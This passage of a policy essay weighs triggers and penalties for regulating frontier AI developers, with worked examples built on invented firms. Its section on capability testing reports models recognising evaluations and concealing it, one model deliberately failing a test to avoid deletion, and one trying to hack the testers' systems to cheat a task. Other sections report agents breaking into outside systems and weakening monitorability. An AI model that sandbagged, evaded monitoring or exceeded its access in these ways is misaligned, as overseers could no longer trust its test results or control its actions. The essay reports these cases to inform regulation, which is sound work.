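The relationship also changes every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and they range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, the compute it needs would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate and in about seven months at the fastest. If one consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, counting compute would probably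 stop working altogether.

Developers can also add computation after training. A model that reasons through a problem at length, or tries it a hundred times and keeps the best answer, often succeeds at things it can't do in one quick attempt. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. That is a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. The paper found no regime that attaches a duty to the computation a model uses while it runs.

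OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, was an early example. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Legislators could count the compute used to run a model as well as the compute used to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two, which it describes as imperfect. The bigger problem may be legal certainty. A developer knows its training compute when training ends, but its customers may choose how long the model works on each question, so a model could cross the threshold because a customer paid for more thorough answers.

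A company can also stay under a threshold by building on an existing model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute for a new model by a factor of up to about ten. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count fine-tuning compute. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so counting it will rarely push a model over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention compute used to generate artificial training data, or specify whether a developer counts the same work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Regulators can settle these questions, but developers can then design around each new rule.

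Improving algorithms are a reason to lower thresholds. But in 2025 France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Erben and colleagues also recommended raising it, to 10^26, because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to exceed the current threshold within months, and the Commission hadn't committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

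The disagreement is partly about which of two purposes the threshold should serve, and a single number can't serve both. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger has to fall as algorithms improve. Erben and colleagues instead propose using it to direct a small staff of officials to the 10 or 20 most advanced models, which means raising it as the largest training runs grow. Those runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

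### The size of the developer

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers rather than particular models. American law already regulates banks and insurers in much this way, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails.

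Some risks don't belong to any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Both models could pass if the law required each to be assessed only on its own.

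Regulating the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is hard when developers constantly adjust and recombine old ones. A developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it has found, and report sooner if it is about to take a step likely to produce one.

The paper's sample trigger is more than $1 billion of spending on advanced AI research and development in the previous or current calendar year. Accountants can measure that spending cheaply, a company can predict when it will cross the threshold, and start-ups are well below it. A developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control. Such a scheme would also be hard to hide because there are so few companies at the frontier.

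The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. As a given capability gets cheaper, a spending threshold starts to cover the wrong companies, although the largest developers would still need watching for risks that appear in their models first.

Which developers a law covers also depends on how it measures size. An invented laboratory, Dogwood, raises $6 billion from investors and spends $4 billion of it on AI over three years. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it only for its own research, and sells nothing. The Carnegie trigger covers Dogwood because the laboratory must have spent over $1 billion on AI in at least one of those years.

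The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July requires revenue as well as spending for its upper two tiers. Dogwood spends four times the minimum for the middle tier but doesn't meet the revenue requirement, so it falls in neither. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts affiliates' revenue but defines an affiliate by control, so a rich investor with a small stake wouldn't change the result.

Dogwood would still have to report safety incidents and could receive an emergency order. But it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or registration, and it would have to publish a report on the model only if it released the model. Officials might hear nothing about one of the most capable models in the country until something went wrong.

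Revenue is a poor trigger for this reason. It measures how much customers pay a developer, which helps in setting an affordable fine but is a poor guide to the danger of a model that nobody outside the company has used. Congress could fix this by letting spending alone trigger the framework and audit duties, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

### Measured capability

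A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger itself, which is why the White House chose a classified benchmark for its voluntary scheme. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but not rule one out, because a model that fails may succeed with better instructions or tools.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In December 2026 it reported that in 96 percent of the episodes of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

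A model that suspects it is being tested could still behave as it normally would. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more worrying figure from Anthropic's own audits, in which researchers looked for signs of awareness inside the model. A judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little or nothing on whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so a regulator wouldn't know how far to correct a reassuring score.

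IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. It also reports that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognized evaluations 80 percent of the time but said so in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Testers who rely on what a model writes would miss most of this awareness. Apollo Research (2026) expects concealment to get harder to detect as models improve, so the tests could become less reliable for the models that most need testing.

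Scores can also be too high. AISI accidentally gave one model a hacking task that was impossible to solve, and the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's test systems. If it had succeeded, it might have received a high score for a task it couldn't do, although breaking into those systems would have shown a different dangerous ability.

Good tests are expensive, and some are risky. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It paused its most dangerous evaluations and spent weeks tightening security before it could resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A regulator also needs access to the model, which a law could require but a voluntary scheme can't. In September, Anthropic released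 Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

Companies also get the least warning when the tier depends on capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, when some of the dangers would first appear. They add that a law triggered by dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them, the same incentive that Anthropic admitted its own policy created. They would therefore use such triggers cautiously, and only for properties that a model clearly exhibits.

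### Incidents and near misses

An incident shows what a model and its developer did. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A law can therefore respond to a near miss before a disaster happens. But the bill's definitions don't explain "loss of control", so a developer could argue that a model leaving its test environment for ten minutes doesn't qualify.

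A trigger based on incidents also works only if somebody notices them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth case, from January. A rule that requires developers to report within 72 hours is of limited use when an incident goes unnoticed for seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

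Detection may get harder still. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Incidents also depend on luck and circumstances. All four of Anthropic's cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. An equally dangerous model could have a clean record because its developer used a different partner or never searched its transcripts. If reported incidents raised a developer's tier and a clean record lowered it, the law would favour developers that did the least to look for incidents. It would be safer to let incidents raise a developer's tier but never let a clean record lower it.

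### How the best threshold moves with the possible harm

Any trigger will sometimes miss a dangerous model and sometimes flag a harmless one. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, so where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose developers release 200 models over several years, and 10 of them (5 percent) are dangerous. A regulator gives each model a danger score out of 100 and puts every model above some cut-off in the upper tier. The invented error rates below are for three cut-offs and for a regulator that ignores the scores and puts every model in the upper tier.

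| Cut-off | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 19 |
| 60 | 20% | 30% | 2 | 57 |
| 40 | 10% | 50% | 1 | 95 |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0 | 190 |

Dangerous models are rare, so even with the strictest standard of proof, a cut-off of 80, most flagged models are harmless (19 out of 24).

Each false alarm costs $10 million in unnecessary checks and delay. Each missed model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that the upper tier's safeguards would have prevented. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, each missed model costs $50 million on average. At a cut-off of 80, the 19 false alarms and 5 missed models cost $440 million in total (19 × $10 million + 5 × $50 million). The next table repeats the calculation for costlier disasters, in millions of dollars.

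| Cut-off | $50 billion disaster | $200 billion | $600 billion | $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 440 | 1,190 | 3,190 | 10,190 |
| 60 | 670 | 970 | 1,770 | 4,570 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,550 | 2,950 |
| None | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |

The cut-off score with the lowest cost falls from 80 to 60 to 40 as the possible harm grows. For a $2 trillion disaster, the regulator does best by ignoring the scores and treating every model as dangerous.

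The general rule is to put a model in the upper tier if the probability that it is dangerous, given its score, exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the average cost of a miss. If F is $10 million, this threshold is about 17 percent when M is $50 million and about 0.5 percent when M is $2 billion. At a cut-off of 40, the test clears 96 models, one of which is dangerous. That is about 1 percent, which is above the 0.5 percent threshold, so when M is $2 billion even a model that has passed belongs in the upper tier.

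F matters as much as M. If the upper tier required a licence and a delay worth $300 million, the regulator facing a $2 trillion disaster would need a probability of about 13 percent, and the best of these options would again be a cut-off of 80. Crude evidence can therefore justify a cheap duty, such as reporting incidents, but an expensive duty needs better evidence or a much larger possible harm. This is a reasonable defence of compute thresholds, as long as legislators don't attach very costly duties to them.

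The example also assumes that the regulator knows the error rates, which is doubtful if models can recognise tests. Suppose half the dangerous models recognised the test and scored close to zero, while the test still caught the others at the old rates. If a disaster cost $600 billion, the best cut-off would now cost about $4.2 billion in all, compared with $1.9 billion for treating every model as dangerous. This could lend some support to prohibition, but a ban would make each false alarm cost far more than $10 million.

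### Working with imperfect triggers

Since the triggers have different weaknesses, a law can use one to cover for another.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Cost to measure | Ease of evasion | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose, and declining as methods change | Low | Moderate, through reused models and computation after training | Good before training, apart from disputes over what to count |
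| Revenue and spending | Indirect; misses dangerous models from small companies | Very low | Hard for spending; easy for revenue if a company doesn't sell its model | Good |
| Measured capability | Best when a test finds a danger; poor when it finds none | High | Moderate, and easier if the developer runs the tests | Poor before training |
| Incidents | Good evidence when one comes to light; silence proves little | High if a developer searches properly | Easy for a developer that doesn't look | Depends on how the law defines an incident |

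Suppose a law acts when either of two tests flags a model. If each test misses 20 percent of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, the law will miss only 4 percent. But if each also flags 30 percent of harmless models, together they will flag 51 percent. And if a model can detect one test, it can probably detect the other, in which case the second adds little. It makes more sense to combine different kinds of evidence. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, published studies of how to assess models by compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risks.

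Given the calculation above, crossing a compute threshold could first oblige a developer to notify the regulator and give testers access. High spending could add the framework and audit requirements. A bad test result or a serious incident could then lead to limits on the model itself, whatever its size. Congress would have to make each trigger sufficient on its own, because requiring two of them together keeps Dogwood out of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers.

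A safety margin is simpler. A regulator can act on a score well below the one it fears, or set a compute threshold at a tenth of the operations that a dangerous model now needs. This causes more false alarms, and a margin on compute shrinks as algorithms improve. At the rates in *The Closing Window*, a tenfold margin would be gone in seven months to two years. A margin also doesn't help with a model that hides an ability completely.

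Regulators can restore a margin if they have the power to revise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the EU threshold twice a year. The Commission made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This is unfortunate because those criteria would help the Commission deal with dangerous models that any compute threshold would miss.

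The FRONTIER Act allows only increases to the compute threshold, even though it tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. The Act requires reviews only every two years, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability would fall at least ninefold at the same rates. Power to move the threshold in both directions would be better, but it would also give companies and governments a reason to lobby, as France and Germany did in Brussels.

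When the evidence is unclear, the law can put the burden of proof on the developer. The EU does this when a company contests its model's classification, and the company must base its case on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. This doesn't make the measurement more accurate, but doubt counts against the developer, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. Alder could probably get its routing model reclassified quickly, because testers could give the model every advantage and still get nothing dangerous out of it. Birch would have a much harder time, and officials shouldn't accept a clean score from its model unless the testers had also checked whether it was deliberately underperforming.

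## How large must a penalty be to change a developer's behaviour?

A developer that the law has put in the right tier still has to choose between obeying and risking a penalty. Economists model this choice as a comparison between what a company gains from a breach and what it expects to pay. Managers don't always reason this way, as the study of Australian nursing homes showed, but the comparison is a useful check on a proposed fine. If it shows that a breach would be profitable, then preventing the breach depends on something other than the fine.

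### When a breach pays

The standard account is Gary Becker's paper *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money on something else.

Suppose a company would gain G from a breach, the sanction is S, and the chance that the company has to pay it is p. With probability p the company ends up with G − S, and otherwise it keeps all of G. On average it gets:

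p(G − S) + (1 − p)G = G − pS

The breach therefore pays if G is greater than pS. To deter it, the sanction has to be greater than G divided by p.

Suppose Birch, the invented developer with the dangerous model, can save $50 million by skipping tests that the law requires, and has a 10 percent chance of being penalised for it. To deter Birch, the sanction has to exceed $500 million. A $100 million fine would be twice what Birch saved, but it would cost Birch only $10 million on average. The threshold would fall to $100 million if the chance of a penalty were 50 percent, and rise to $2.5 billion if it were 2 percent.

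The chance that a developer pays a fine, p, is lower than the chance that its breach is discovered, because the regulator also has to win in court. If officials have a 20 percent chance of finding the breach and then a 50 percent chance of proving it, p is 10 percent. Delay also weakens the penalty. If Birch discounts future money at 15 percent a year, a $500 million fine due in five years is equivalent to a fine of about $250 million paid today.

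Halving the chance of detection while doubling the sanction makes no difference in the formula. But investigators and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. This would work badly for frontier AI, because a company can't pay more than it has. Becker also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is so severe.

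A penalty's effect also depends on the company's attitude to risk. A small chance of a ruinous fine deters a cautious company more than the expected fine would suggest, while a company that likes to take risks responds more to the chance of detection than to the size of the fine. Becker cites statistical work on seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the punishment. Those offenders were mostly individuals, so the finding may not apply to companies. But a developer that has staked everything on reaching a capability first may be somewhat inclined to take risks.

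### Sanctions based on gain and sanctions based on harm

The sanction in Birch's case depends on what Birch gained. A legislature could instead base it on the harm divided by the chance of detection. A company would then break the rule only if it gained more than everyone else lost. For conduct that does more harm than good, either method deters the company as long as officials measure correctly.

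Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, show that court errors can undermine deterrence more easily when penalties are based on the offender's gain than when they are based on the harm. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from a harmful act and is certain to have to pay whatever a court estimates the gain to be. If the court estimates $950, the person still profits by $50, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the person must pay for the harm instead, a court could greatly underestimate a $200,000 harm and still deter the act.

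They also calculated the effect for a million invented people whose gains, and the harms they cause, both range from $1 to $100. When courts could be wrong by up to $1, sanctions based on gain cut the total benefit to society by 32 percent compared with perfect measurement, while sanctions based on harm cut it by less than 1 percent. Even when courts could misjudge the harm by up to $25, the loss was only 4 percent.

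For frontier AI, errors in estimating harm could be much larger than that. A skipped test usually hurts nobody, so officials would have to estimate how much danger it added. If one official thinks it added a one-in-10,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $200 million and the sanction, with a 10 percent chance of detection, is $2 billion. Another official who thinks the added chance was one in a million would set the sanction at $20 million. Birch's savings are much easier to estimate, because its accounts record what it pays for testing.

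A reasonable compromise is to fine a company a large multiple of its gain, and more if the breach exposed people to severe harm. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American racketeering law allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. But if the chance of detection is 10 percent, the fine must be more than ten times the gain to deter a breach. Setting the fine too high does little damage if the legislature wants nobody to break the rule, though it could make companies too cautious where the rule is vague.

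### Why graver breaches need heavier sanctions

Sanctions have to rise with the seriousness of the offence to give people a reason not to commit a worse one. Economists call this marginal deterrence. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, explains why setting one enormous sanction for every breach fails. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, the thief might as well steal $5,000.

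Suppose Birch can skip one of two outside tests, which saves $5 million, or skip both and invent the results, which saves $50 million. The chance of detection is 10 percent and the sanction is $100 million either way, so the expected penalty is $10 million. On average, Birch would lose $5 million by skipping one test but gain $40 million by inventing the results, so the sanction deters only the minor breach. A sanction of $600 million for inventing results would deter the serious breach too.

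Applying the $600 million sanction to both breaches would cause a different problem. If a Birch manager missed one test by accident, the company would already face the maximum, so lying about it would not increase the penalty.

Stigler mentions that looking harder for serious breaches also makes them more expensive. If specialist investigators raised the chance of catching invented results to 60 percent, the original $100 million would be enough. Repeated breaches are also more likely to be discovered: if each has a 10 percent chance of detection, a developer that breaks the rule on ten releases has a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once, and the investigation may uncover the others. But punishing innocent companies weakens deterrence, because obeying the law then offers less protection from punishment.

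A single statutory maximum can still allow marginal deterrence, since a court can impose less for a minor breach. But the maximum has to be high enough for the penalty for a serious breach to be substantially larger, and California's $1 million limit leaves very little room for that.

### The penalties beside a large developer's revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. At that rate, a developer would take in $68 billion a year, or about $186 million a day. The table compares the maximum penalties with that revenue. The last column gives the largest gain from a violation that each penalty could outweigh, calculated with a 10 percent chance of detection for the first three and certain detection for the emergency orders, since anyone can see whether a public model is still running.

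| Sanction | Maximum | Share of revenue | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | 0.0015% of a year's | $100,000 |
| One FRONTIER Act violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.5% of a year's | $36.5 million |
| EU ceiling for general-purpose models | $2.04 billion | 3% of a year's | $204 million |
| Defying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $10 million a day | 5% of a day's | $10 million a day |
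| Defying a Kill Switch Act shutdown order | $20 million a day | 11% of a day's | $20 million a day |

The developer earns enough to pay the maximum SB 53 fine in about eight minutes. Even if California caught every violation, the fine alone wouldn't deter one that saved $50 million. The FRONTIER Act penalty for a year-long violation would also be too small if the chance of detection were 10 percent, though it would be enough if the chance were above about 14 percent. At 10 percent, only the European maximum is high enough, and the Commission would have to impose at least a quarter of it.

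The gain can easily be larger than $50 million, because a breach may save time as well as money. If skipping a test lets the developer release a model 30 days early, and the model earns $10 million a day after costs, the gain is $300 million. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the sanction would have to exceed $3 billion to remove the incentive, which is above the European ceiling.

These comparisons leave out the other costs of being publicly found to have broken the law. A bank or a health service might cancel its contract with a developer that lied about its pathogen tests, and that could cost the developer far more than $1 million. SB 53 probably relies more on this kind of damage than on its fines. But it is a weak deterrent, because customers may not care about a breach that doesn't affect them.

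The emergency penalties look heavier, but a developer also has more to gain by ignoring an emergency order. Suppose an order covers a model that brings in about $62 million a day, a third of the developer's revenue, and costs $35 million a day to run. Ignoring the order would earn the developer about $27 million a day, more than either bill's daily penalty.

### Stacked violations and prison

Several violations at once can multiply the totals. Under the FRONTIER Act, five violations that lasted a year could cost $1.8 billion, close to the European ceiling. The fines for defying an emergency order also apply to each violation separately, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer that ignored all three restrictions in an order might owe $30 million a day, slightly more than the $27 million it earned by doing so.

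The result depends on whether a court counts, for example, three restrictions in one order as three violations or one. Under SB 53, a developer would have to commit more than 500 violations before the maximum exceeded $500 million, and no ordinary release involves that many duties. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by linking the daily fine to revenue. A daily maximum of 0.1 percent of this developer's annual revenue would be $68 million, and the total would pass $500 million on the eighth day.

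Criminal liability also changes the calculation, because the executive who chose to break the rule would serve a prison sentence personally. A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, and the executive may have earned a bonus for the early release. Under the FRONTIER Act, only wilful defiance of an emergency order would lead to prison. Prosecutors could often prove that easily, because the company would have received a written order and the model would still be running. For most other breaches, the bill relies on fines.

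### Why fines can't cover a catastrophe

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this affects behaviour before any accident, because someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

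In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, and spending more reduces the chance of an accident, q(x). If an accident would do harm H, the socially optimal x minimises x + q(x)H. A company whose assets A are smaller than H minimises x + q(x)A instead, so it spends too little on care, and the smaller its assets, the less it spends.

Suppose a developer, Birch, is worth $100 billion and its model has a five-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. A $300 million safeguard would reduce the chance to four in 1,000, which would save society $2 billion in expected harm. But even if Birch must pay for any harm it causes, it can't lose more than the $100 billion it is worth. The safeguard therefore reduces Birch's expected loss by only $100 million, so Birch doesn't buy it.

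A careful company still pays for the harm it causes under strict liability, but not under negligence law. If courts would treat leaving out the safeguard as careless, buying it for $300 million would be worthwhile under negligence law because it would free Birch from its entire $500 million expected loss. Shavell therefore finds that low assets weaken care less under negligence than under strict liability. This result depends on courts knowing which safeguards a careful developer would use.

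Damages also come only after the harm. A fine for breaking a safety rule largely avoids both problems, because it can come earlier and only has to outweigh the gain from the breach, not match the size of the catastrophe. The $500 million that would deter Birch from skipping its tests is half a percent of what Birch is worth. But officials can fine a developer only for conduct that a rule forbids, and the catastrophe might come from something that nobody thought to forbid.

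Liability covers more unforeseen harms than regulation does. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares the two by who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. A developer knows its own model better than a regulator does, which favours liability, but its limited assets may not cover the harm it causes, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because they have different weaknesses.

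### Strict liability for the most capable models

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes increasing liability as models become more dangerous. Training or running a system that is highly general, capable and autonomous would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, and the developer would be strictly liable for any harm the system did. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

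Weaker models would have safe harbours, where ordinary fault-based liability would apply. One would cover models below a compute threshold, and another would cover AI that performs below human expert level. Alder's warehouse model would probably qualify, but Birch's wouldn't, so a worker injured by Birch's model wouldn't have to prove that Birch had been careless. Developers would also have a reason to keep a model narrow if it didn't need to be general.

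The law professor Gabriel Weil defends strict liability in the magazine Noema by comparing AI with driving. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court in a negligence case would examine how Birch tested its model but probably not whether Birch should have trained it. Under strict liability, people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers already pay for the harm they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions.

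Strict liability is therefore better at discouraging projects that are too dangerous to start. But it doesn't give Birch any more money to pay with, and in the example above it left Birch with no reason to buy the safeguard. A regulator would still have to require the safeguard.

One way to put more money at stake is to make other frontier developers pay what the responsible company can't. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would leave more money for victims and give companies a reason to monitor one another instead of racing. The companies might set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. If Birch had four rivals, each also worth $100 billion and liable for the damage Birch couldn't cover, Birch's safeguard would save each of them $100 million in expected losses, so together they could pay for it and still save money.

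The rivals would have to know what Birch was doing, and Birch would have to let them inspect its work. A careful developer might resent paying for a reckless one, particularly if it could not stop the reckless developer. Antitrust law would still limit what the companies could agree to do.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, by having courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that shows the risk of a much larger one. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is to make the damages developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

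Suppose Birch's model has a one-in-100 chance of breaking into a hospital's computers and doing $20 million of damage. It also has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a related $2 trillion disaster, for an expected harm of $200 million. Nobody could collect damages after the disaster, so the court would charge Birch for that risk in the hospital case. It would divide the $200 million by the one-in-100 chance of the hospital break-in and award $20 billion. Birch's expected payment for the disaster risk would then be $200 million, equal to the expected harm.

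Birch could pay a punitive award of $20 billion, but an American court might not be able to order one that large, because it would be a thousand times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

The method also works only if a smaller accident comes first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause smaller accidents first. If the hospital break-in were as rare as the disaster, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and Birch would be judgment-proof again.

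Developers might also prevent the warnings without preventing the disaster. Birch could train its model to stay away from hospitals but leave it just as able to escape control. Weil acknowledges this danger and would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected. Punitive damages would apply only if the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one. Courts would need good technical evidence to judge that, and researchers have little of it so far.

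Lawyers disagree about how much tort law, which lets injured people sue, can achieve. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect it mostly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that it should have the main role. Weil's case is strong for harms that a developer can pay for, because liability doesn't depend on officials foreseeing the danger. For the worst harms, the case for relying on regulation is stronger because of the problem of missing warnings.

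### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance can make a company pay for risks larger than its assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected loss is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person pays for much more of the expected harm and may decide not to go ahead with the activity.

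The effect of insurance on care depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions are taken. A precaution that cuts the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves the uninsured person $100 on average. It would reduce an insured person's premium by $500, but only if the insurer knew about it. If the insurer can't see the precaution, the insured person has less reason to take it than without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the accident. In Shavell's earlier paper, a utility with a $1 billion policy might cut back on staff training if that didn't affect its premium.

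An insurer could check whether Birch requires two people to approve every copy of its model's weights. The insurer would have much more trouble telling whether Birch's testers had really tried to make the model misbehave. Compulsory insurance without independent audits could therefore make frontier AI less safe.

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' potentially dangerous capabilities increase, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). Alder might need a small policy and Birch one for tens of billions of dollars. This is one of the few proposals in which the financial burden would depend on danger rather than company size. Like Bengio's insurance proposal, it can't cover losses that insurers refuse to take on.

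A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which keeps their own money at stake. Shavell objects that this rule excludes too many companies. A chemical plant might be able to cause $2 million of damage but have an expected cost of only $100,000. Its owner might be willing to pay the $100,000 but not have $2 million. For AI, the rule would exclude start-ups and leave only the largest developers.

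### Personal liability and the power to suspend

Shavell suggests that people with too few assets to fear a lawsuit may still fear prison. Aguirre would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. Personal liability would still threaten an executive who knew that a catastrophe would bankrupt the company anyway.

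Punishing executives who weren't at fault is harder to defend. The forum essay *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should …* points out that a compute provider, a developer, a company that deploys the model and a user may all contribute to the same harm. Ordinary criminal law can already deal with a malicious user, whose intent prosecutors can prove. It makes sense to reserve prison for conduct an executive clearly controlled, such as inventing test results or ignoring an order. Even then, some executives might avoid asking questions so that nobody could show what they knew. Requiring them to sign off personally on each safety report would make that harder.

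Suspension deals most directly with the problem of timing, because officials can stop a model before it harms anyone. They don't have to calculate the harm or consider whether the company can pay. A 45-day order against the model that earns $27 million a day would also cost the developer about $1.2 billion, more than three times the maximum for a year-long violation of one of the FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties. But suspension works only while the developer still controls the model, and only if officials know something is wrong.

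### Heavier sanctions and concealment

The chance of detection is fixed in the formula, but a company can lower it. Suppose Congress raises the sanction for skipping tests from $600 million to $2 billion. Birch responds by keeping results out of emails and sending awkward questions through its lawyers, and the chance of detection falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. Birch's expected cost drops from $60 million to $40 million, so a breach that saves $50 million, which was unprofitable under the lower sanction, becomes profitable.

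This objection works well against raising every fine, but less well against fining developers most heavily for concealment, so that hiding a breach costs more than reporting it.

Daily fines can discourage a company from confessing, because the amount it owes grows the longer it waits. Suppose Birch has hidden the theft of its model's weights for 300 days, at $1 million a day. If it confesses, it may owe $300 million. If it stays silent for another year and has a 10 percent chance of discovery, its expected fine is at most about $66 million. Congress could offer a discount to companies that come forward before investigators find them, but at these odds the discount would have to be almost 80 percent to make confessing less expensive than staying silent. If investigators had an even chance of finding the theft, Birch would do better to confess and pay the full $300 million.

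## Can regulators enforce binding rules in time, and at what cost?

A penalty deters a developer only if officials detect violations and act on them. The EU offers the best evidence so far on whether they can do both. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

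### Who found out about the Hugging Face break-in

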